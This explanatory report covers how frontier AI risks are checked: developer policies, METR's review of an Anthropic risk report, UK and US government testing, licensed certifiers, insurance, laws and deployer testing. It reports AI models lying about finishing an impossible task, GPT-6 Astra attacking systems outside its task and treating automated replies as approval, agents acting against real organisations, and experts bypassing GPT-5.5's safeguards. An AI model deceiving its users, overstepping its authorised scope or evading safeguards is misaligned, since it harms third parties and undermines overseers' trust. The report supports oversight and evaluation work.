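Developers follow this model only in part. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group performs some of the duties of a risk function, but the company's leaders appoint its members and chair. The leaders also decide whether to reappoint members after each one-year term, so a member who objects often may not be kept on. The framework provides for outside audits of OpenAI's security controls, but not of its release decisions. OpenAI promises to carry out its own yearly assessment of its Frontier Governance Framework.

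Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer combines jobs that the model would separate. The officer interprets the policy, approves releases, proposes changes to the policy and receives reports of violations. Employees can send reports to someone else, and reports about the officer must go to at least one board member. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each Risk Report, but by July the policy called only for comprehensive internal feedback. Colleagues who are separate from the report's authors may still give that feedback, but Anthropic no longer promises that they will.

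Anthropic comes closer to having a third line because, about once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the decisions were right, so Anthropic could pass the review even if following the procedures led to a bad decision.

### METR reviews Anthropic's reasoning

In another arrangement, the developer runs the tests and an outsider checks the developer's reasoning. This check costs much less than repeating the tests and can expose mistakes that more testing would not. METR did this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report.

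This part dealt with AI that automates research, which could make AI and other dangerous technologies advance too quickly for anyone to control. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe this way. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

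According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR's team began work on March 6 and delivered its conclusions on April 27. Anthropic gave the team an internal review of the report, the survey questions, details of follow-up conversations with employees, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared messaging channel.

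METR found the survey much weaker than Anthropic had suggested. The most reassuring answer an employee could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model met the threshold, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though everyone surveyed saw a substantial risk that it did.

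The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees could see from the title and opening line which safety threshold their answers would help rule in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave a less reassuring answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, but not the employees who had given the answer it hoped for. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, although it had only summaries of them.

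METR also found a counting error. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not answer.

METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which treated full automation of AI research as the danger point. METR replied that progress could accelerate dramatically before then, for example if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. Even a perfect survey about whether AI could replace researchers would not rule out this earlier acceleration.

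METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment mainly on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Some of the evidence that convinced METR did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so the review supports Anthropic's conclusion better than its decision to release.

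METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would make small corrections, including one about the employee who had not answered. In the second, METR dropped one significant and one minor criticism but kept its objections to the survey and to the argument about full automation. It also recommended surveying more employees, using neutral wording and letting them answer with any percentage.

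Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. It had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. But Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and METR had no power to delay its release. Such a review would influence a release more if the developer had to answer its objections before releasing the model.

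### Should the developer remain the main measurer?

The developer knows its model best and can fix the problems it finds. It also has to measure risks long before release. OpenAI requires protections during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, and companies use new models internally before customers see them. Outsiders are rarely present at that stage, apart from the few embedded evaluators.

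Developers can also run tests that an ordinary outside evaluator can't. To estimate what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI also repeats its automated tests for every covered model, and says more frequent releases have made automation necessary. The few dozen outside evaluators could not keep up with this testing at every company.

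Commercial deadlines weaken this case. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a review of its policy's first year that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The policy required tests every three months, but Anthropic found that this schedule pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, and it judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but the same company had set the deadline, missed it, assessed the harm and relaxed the rule.

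Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is reasonable advice for avoiding needless delays, but it may also discourage the group from recommending a long and expensive delay when one is necessary.

A bigger problem is that the developer can rewrite its own policy. In 2024 Anthropic reaffirmed a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to meet its full safety recommendations regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched.

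Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. The argument is serious, and a pause probably does the most good when no competitor is about to catch up. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, and the new promise is weakest in a close race, when the commercial pressure to release is strongest.

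OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic has no equivalent duty to keep its protections stronger, but its board and the Trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

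Anthropic also has a firmer procedure than OpenAI for changing its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and the company's leaders decide. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to the company's process when asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back. The process prevents a chief executive from quietly dropping a rule alone, but everyone involved belongs to the company or to a body it created.

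Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, making it stricter in some ways and looser in others. In April it gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction in its public Risk Reports, as its previous report had already done. It also stopped promising to show the full reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

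The July version also clarified the threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them. The wording could matter soon, because the threshold involves a doubling in the rate of progress, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. However, the two figures use different baselines.

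A developer could give up some of this control without needing outsiders to run the tests. It could fix the limits for each model before testing starts, and apply any looser rule only to later models. It could also let one reviewer outside the product team delay a release until someone has investigated a specific concern.

The insurer can't impose these rules on its supplier, but it can ask whether the developer tested for false records before releasing the agent, what failure rate would have stopped the release, and who could have insisted on stopping it. If the developer set no such rate, its approval of the release is weak evidence that the agent will leave a late claim open.

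## Government testers and licensed private certifiers

Two government institutes test some of the leading models before release. Their tests might give an insurer a check besides its supplier's own approval, but neither institute can keep a model off the market. Several legislatures have considered licensing private certifiers to check developers, and some critics of that plan would rather make developers buy liability insurance.

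### What the government institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Developers give them nearly final versions of models, and their staff test what the models can do, mainly in areas that affect national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They may also try to get past the models' safeguards.

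CAISI works under agreements with developers. It made the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*, the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't hide what the models can do.

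AISI also relies on developers' cooperation. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and no UK law entitles it to see an unreleased model. A developer can therefore refuse access, limit it, or release a model while AISI still has doubts.

The institutes don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model. But once people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw their copies, so a warning may come too late to prevent much harm.

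### GPT-5.5 and its final safeguards

OpenAI let both institutes test GPT-5.5 before releasing it in April 2026. Each received a version representative of the one planned for launch and another that refused fewer cyber requests. Both tested the model's cyber skills. CAISI also tested its biology skills, and AISI also tested its safeguards against misuse.

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a method that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

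So the public had a government finding that earlier safeguards had failed, but no government finding about the safeguards customers would get. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious bypass its other outside testers had found and verified. This is useful evidence about known methods, but AISI had just shown that experts could find a new bypass within a working day.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it accepted that the safeguards might well be sound. The first claim is a little harsh, since outsiders did test the final version, although OpenAI ran the testing and reported the results. The article is right that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to AISI. AISI would not have needed the power to refuse the release if it could have delayed it until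 it had a working copy and time to test it.

Neither institute's work on GPT-5.5, as OpenAI reported it, covered anything like the insurer's problem. Apollo Research came closer by giving the model an impossible programming task. The model did not deceive in any of Apollo's other tests of covert action, but it lied about completing this task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. That result should worry the insurer, because a claims agent whose repairer never replies also has a task it cannot honestly finish.

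### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its instructions

By September 2026, AISI had also published a test of behaviour, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In several recent incidents, AI agents had attacked real systems when instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would do something similar. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system. AISI also turned off the classifiers, separate programs designed to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it.

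GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI reworded the instructions to limit the task explicitly to a list of local components, Astra still occasionally attacked targets not on the list, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of its failures.

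Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Astra also attacked most often, so a buyer may be wrong to find it reassuring that an agent asks first. The insurer should find out what its own agent does when it asks a supervisor for permission to close a claim and receives an out-of-office message.

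These percentages do not estimate how often customers will see such behaviour, because OpenAI's normal safeguards would be on and few customers use the model for cyber evaluations. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation of the results. Comparing models is more informative, although one model may detect a simulation more readily than another.

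AISI published the results on September 28, after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, so the first customers chose the model without seeing them. The test also depended on knowing how earlier models had failed. AISI says finding new kinds of failure remains an open technical problem.

### Should the state do the testing?

A government institute has no model to sell and doesn't depend on developers for contracts. It can use intelligence about how attackers work, which the state would not share with a company. AISI already shares work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A government institute can also run the same tests on competing companies' models and publish the comparison, which METR avoided in its pilot with four developers. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the public has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one, and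 an institute with access to all the developers' models could provide one.

A government still has its own interests, which may make officials reluctant to hold up a popular model. The parliamentary committee that called for tougher UK rules in November 2026 also hoped that AI would add up to £400 billion to the economy over ten years and that AI assurance would become a major export industry. Governments are also customers. Transformer noted reports that the US National Security Agency was using an unreleased Anthropic model.

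Political direction is a more specific concern in the United States. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department reportedly dropped its choice for CAISI's director, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, during his onboarding. Neither report shows that politics has changed a test result. But elected officials can decide what CAISI looks for, and an institute that focuses on national security may never test whether a model falsifies office records.

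Public bodies can also make technical mistakes. During one of AISI's cyber exercises, which tested seven models over 122 runs, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI found the problem, published an incident report and later tightened the security of its tests, but a state tester still needs outside scrutiny. State testers also have to recruit scarce experts on public salaries while AI companies compete for them.

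The lack of legal power is harder to fix from within. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's proposal. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims and delay or prohibit a release.

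This division is sensible because AISI would not have to defend its own decision to approve a model when a later test found a fault. But AISI could lose some goodwill, because developers now share unreleased models with an institute that cannot punish them, and they may share less if its findings go straight to a regulator that can. The regulator would therefore need the power to compel access.

The UK has not adopted the proposal. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of the risks of self-improving AI in late 2026, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), but they remained free to decline.

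### Licensing private certifiers

Under the main alternative, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private firms, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, and the government would hold those regulators to its safety standards.

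The policy analyst Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. In his scheme, developers choose whether to join, and those that meet a heightened standard of care are protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their systems. The non-profit Fathom turned this approach into model legislation.

In the insurer's case, the arrangement might work as follows. The state requires office agents to keep accurate records even under deadline pressure. An IVO applies for a licence and shows how it would test for this and what failure rate it would accept. A developer hires the IVO, which tests the model and examines the company's procedures. If the developer passes, it receives a certificate. The state checks the IVO's work from time to time and withdraws the licence if that work is poor.

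Supporters of licensed private certifiers argue that legislators understand these models less well than the people building them, and that a detailed rule will soon be out of date. A private firm can change its tests in a week. Firms competing for business also have a reason to find cheaper and better methods.

Outcomes are hard to turn into tests. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, Fathom's list of outcomes includes child safety, data privacy, controllability and interpretability. "Controllability" probably covers an agent that breaks a rule to meet a target, but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. If the state doesn't set one, the IVO decides whether to tolerate 1 false record in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The IVO would then be deciding how much risk the public should bear, a decision the UK committee would give to ministers.

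In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". Her examples include an agent that handles insurance disputes, for which no standard benchmark exists. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI says agents are the hardest systems to test because they can face so many situations. An outside auditor may have to test individual parts and then judge whether the whole is probably safe.

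Independent verification organizations (IVOs) could still be useful before standards are complete, if each certificate lists the scenarios tested, the failure rate and the model version. An insurer could not judge the risk from a certificate that only labels the model "controllable".

### Shopping for a certifier

Most of these proposals let the developer choose its IVO and pay it, so competition can reward an IVO for leniency as well as for good testing. AI Frontiers calls this arrangement a key design flaw. Auditors at the Gujarat factories hid most violations from the regulator until the plants could no longer choose their auditors, which suggests that the fear of leniency is realistic.

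Even honest IVOs could issue a misleading certificate. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe developer, and their mistakes are independent. If an unsafe developer can apply to five IVOs and conceal the refusals, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows up to five IVOs.

The state could reduce this risk by requiring developers to register every application and requiring IVOs to publish every refusal. A second IVO would then know about the first one's objections. But a developer could still go straight to the IVO with the easiest tests, so the state might also assign each developer an IVO or pay IVOs from a common fund.

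Another remedy is to supervise the certifiers. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, quoted by Fathom, accepts that people will always suspect bias in "a pay-for-play business". He wants accreditors to ensure that all certifiers follow the same rules. An accreditor can confirm that a firm has competent staff and a policy on conflicts of interest, but is less likely to discover that the firm overlooked 18 false records unless the accreditor repeats some of the tests.

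AISI and CAISI don't have enough staff to certify every model, but they could test a random sample of the models that IVOs had passed. If their scenarios were comparable to the IVOs', the state would have evidence about an IVO's accuracy when deciding whether to renew its licence.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory where the harm could be catastrophic, as with cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over AI. For harm to individual people and property, Fathom prefers a voluntary system that rewards certified companies with sales, legal clarity and access to insurance. The insurer's false notes would fall under the voluntary system. Fathom also says that competition between IVOs suits the voluntary system better than the compulsory one, a significant concession from an organisation that promotes a marketplace of them.

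### Compulsory insurance instead

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer has a reason to assess developers accurately because it loses money when it misjudges the risk.

Suppose correcting a false note in a claim file costs £2,000. At the two failure rates in the insurer's reports, its 2,000 late claims would produce about 6 or about 60 false notes a year. An underwriter that covers the cost would expect to pay £12,000 or £120,000. If it accepts the lower rate and the higher one is correct, it pays £108,000 a year more than it planned. A certifier that makes the same mistake keeps its fee and may not learn of the error.

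An underwriter can also have a broader interest in safety than any single customer, according to an essay published by LawAI, a legal research institute. A fire-resistant house helps protect the houses around it. Its owner doesn't benefit from that protection, but a company that insures most of the street pays fewer claims. An underwriter covering several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone. The author works for an AI insurance firm and so has a stake in the argument, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

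Insurers may not want to provide this cover. According to Tech Policy Press, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the industry sees the technology as too much of a "black box". If a law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would amount to a ban or, more likely, lead to a series of exemptions.

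CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mostly to missing information. Underwriters cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. They therefore cannot price *adverse selection*, in which the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy cover, or *moral hazard*, in which a company takes less care because somebody else pays for its mistakes. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says insurers never developed good ways to verify customers' security. CSIS would also use licensed IVOs, which it sees as part of making insurance work.

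An underwriter gets little feedback about rare disasters. If an AI catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, an underwriter has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. It could charge a tenth of the proper price and look successful the whole time. If the disaster then happened, the losses might exceed everything the company owned. By contrast, a busy underwriter would see enough false notes in claim files each year to correct its prices for that risk.

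Trout (2024) proposes a government programme to deal with catastrophes. Developers of models above a certain size would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run based on its risk. Trout recommends setting the fee by *effective compute*, roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. This is a manageable way to charge for greater capability, but it would do little to reward a developer whose model is honest under pressure, because the fee would be the same for any two models trained with the same effective compute, however they behaved.

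### What the laws check

A law can require someone to audit whether a company follows its own safety policy or to measure what the company's model does. An audit requirement is easier to write, but the audit may reveal nothing about the model's behaviour. For example, a developer's policy might promise 300 runs of an office test and set no limit on failures. If the model falsifies a record in 9 of those runs, an auditor can still correctly report that the developer followed its policy.

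The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is mainly of the first kind. AI Frontiers says the bill would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Two Illinois bills, HB 4705 and SB 3261, take the same approach. Transformer says they build on the approach of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by adding checks on whether companies comply with their own safety policies. Such audits can still catch a developer that skips a promised test or conceals the result.

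The White House Accord calls for similar measures, but signing was voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump, who called it morally binding, and the heads of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could appoint the auditor and the committee without measuring how its models behave when they cannot meet a target.

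Certification is voluntary under Connecticut's law, enacted in spring 2026. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) during a multiyear pilot, and their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. California's SB 813 would have gone further, protecting developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session, but other accounts conflict with this, so its status should be checked against the state legislature's record.

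The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out the audits it covers. Enrolment would make a dishonest auditor easier to trace, but it would not show that an auditor is skilled.

The European Union comes closest to requiring measurement. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that does not comply. AISI and CAISI lack these enforcement powers, although a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

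Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, completed in 2025, agree to assess model capabilities and tendencies that could contribute to four serious risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear harm. They must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

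Before the EU settled the Code, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. They pointed out that small companies cannot demand evidence from a dominant AI supplier as a large carmaker can from a parts supplier. Many must accept the AI supplier's terms or do without the model. A compulsory assessment would give them evidence they could not obtain by negotiating.

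Opponents of compulsory assessment reasonably object to its cost and timing. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records that the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that several groups thought the standards too immature. That sum is small for a company that spends billions on a model, but it could be prohibitive for a small firm that adapts one. This is a good reason to limit the requirement to the largest developers at first, as the FRONTIER Act does.

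The AI Act has a separate procedure for high-risk systems, called *conformity assessment*. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider checks its own system against the legal requirements and declares that it complies. An independent "notified body" must assess some biometric systems and regulated products. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

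| Measure and status | Who selects the checker | Who pays | What they check | When | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | The developer's management of risk | While the developer retains an IVO | Compulsory for the largest developers; IVOs report to federal overseers |
| Connecticut pilot (enacted 2026) | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Developer | Whether the developer qualifies for a certificate | During the pilot | A certificate helps in court but is not a full shield |
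| California SB 813 (bill, reported as failed) | Developer | Developer | Compliance with an accredited private body's standards | Before the developer could claim protection | A shield from some lawsuits |
| California AB 1405 (bill, 2025 text) | Whoever commissions the audit | Whoever commissions the audit | The auditor's enrolment, not the AI system | Before an auditor's first covered audit | Auditors would have to enrol |
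| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Developer | The model's capabilities and propensities for four serious risks | Before release and afterwards | Helps a signatory show that it complies with the AI Act |
| AI Act conformity assessment (duties postponed) | Provider checks itself or, for some systems, chooses a notified body | Provider | The high-risk system, against the Act's requirements | Before sale or first use, and after a substantial change | Compulsory for high-risk systems |

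Under each of these measures, the company being examined still chooses its checker, pays it, or both. The EU's requirement to measure propensities also does not cover the insurer's problem, because an occasional false note about a repairer is not one of the Code's four risks. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but not the handling of household claims. Even if the insurer operated in the EU and its supplier followed every rule, the insurer could still be the first to test whether the agent writes a false note on the last afternoon of the month.

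## What the deploying organisation has to test itself

If nobody else has tested the claims agent for false notes, the insurer must do so before relying on it. Even if the developer and outside evaluators have tested it well, the insurer must still do some testing itself, because those testers lack some of the knowledge the test requires.

The insurer has to test the model under the pressures of its own work, because testers can't recreate pressures they don't know about. The developer knows its model best, but the insurer knows what a claim file looks like, which repairers are slow to reply, and how hard the head of claims pushes in the last week of the month.

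Researchers described the same gap at a workshop in June 2024, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind reported that most AI evaluations examine a model in isolation. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that testers often decide what to measure without involving experts in the work itself, which leads to misleading evaluations. In the insurer's case, a software tester might accept any note that names the repairer and the right amount, but a claims handler might know that this repairer never confirms a cost by telephone.

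### Configuration drift

An approval applies to a *configuration*, which is a version of the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and working conditions. *Configuration drift* is the growing difference between the system in use and the one somebody tested. It usually comes from changes that seem too minor to report.

A change to the instructions alone can make an agent break a rule more often. In the office tests by Lee and colleagues, agents under pressure broke a rule about five times as often when it appeared in an internal document as when the user stated it in the request. If the insurer's software team tidies up the agent's instructions by moving the rule about repairers into the procedures manual, false notes could become several times more common even though the model hasn't changed.

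New permissions can make the same behaviour more harmful. A false note does little harm if the agent only drafts it for a supervisor, but it may cost somebody money if the agent can also close the claim. The law firm Steptoe writes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that a change in an agent's authority or access may alter its risk even if the model stays the same.

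The model can also change without the deployer doing anything. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, the law firm Polsinelli warned banks that a vendor can switch the underlying model under a contract signed before the new model existed. A newer model may break rules more often than its predecessor, as GPT-5.5 did in tests by Li and colleagues.

A sensible rule is that an approval lapses when a change could affect how often the agent breaks a rule or how much harm that does. For the insurer, it might work like this:

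| Change | Why it matters | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or further training | Any behaviour may change | Void until the insurer repeats the full test |
| New power to write records, close claims or make payments | The agent has new ways to fail, and failures cost more | Void until the insurer repeats the full test |
| Rule or goal reworded or moved | The agent may give the rule less weight | Void until the insurer repeats the pressure test |
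| Higher target or shorter deadline | The pressure exceeds what the insurer tested | Void until the insurer repeats the pressure test |
| New type of claim | The test included no such claims | Still valid for the old types only |
| Supervisors stop checking a sample of notes | The failure rate may hold, but errors last longer | The person who approved the agent decides again |
| New layout for letters to claimants | Probably no effect on the rule | Still valid after a short repeat test |

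A short repeat test can miss a serious change. Suppose an agent failed in 6 per cent of runs when the insurer approved it. After each small update, the insurer does 100 more runs and investigates if it finds 11 or more failures. If the true rate is still 6 per cent, this rule will cause a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. If the rate has doubled to 12 per cent, the test will catch the change only about two times in three. Short tests are therefore useful after changes that probably don't matter, but they are a poor substitute for the full test when a change probably does. The insurer should also repeat them on a fixed schedule, in case the supplier changes something without saying so.

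### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already had this problem with a simpler kind of AI. In 2018 Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released a statistical model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model only makes predictions, so it has no rules to break under pressure, but its history is good evidence of how much worse a model can perform in a customer's hospital than in its supplier's tests.

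*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers measured the *area under the curve*, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

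The model scored 0.63. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents and other data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the alert setting the hospital used, the model flagged 18 per cent of patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions' summary of the study. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

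Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used a definition that they considered more meaningful to doctors and patients. Both figures could be right, like those in the insurer's two reports, and one of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". But the hospital could answer its question only with the researchers' figure.

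The Michigan result didn't transfer reliably either. External tests of the same model produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that relied on Michigan's independent study instead of Epic's figures could still have badly misjudged how the model would perform on its own patients.

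Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, close to Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86, and beat the first version at every site. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study does not show how well it works without this adjustment.

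Even the improved model needed local testing. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. The researchers also had to exclude about 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients had no blood count in the first hour, and the model's early scores are unreliable without one. That problem depends partly on how quickly a hospital's staff can draw and test blood, so Epic couldn't have measured it in advance.

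In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study found a fault in Epic's original model, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, compared with 95 using the new one. The 2026 study recommends that each health system validate the model locally, and notes that health systems often introduce such tools without doing this.

### Rules for banks, agencies and European deployers

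US bank regulators have long expected banks to test the models they use, including those they buy. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps the idea of *effective challenge*, which requires a model's critics to have enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed where necessary. An insurer's risk staff would lack that standing if they could write a critical report but couldn't get anyone to act on it.

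Under the guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. If it can't because the need is urgent, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider further analysis. A bank should also validate a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

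These principles are useful for the insurer, but they don't formally apply to agents, even in banks. A footnote in the guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text and other content, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance is also unenforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

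*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that US regulators were asking banks in October how they limit, approve, monitor and shut down AI agents. On November 4 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing such systems, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) recommends stronger controls, and possibly more independent validation, where a failure would do more harm. A simple agent that can move money may therefore need more testing than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

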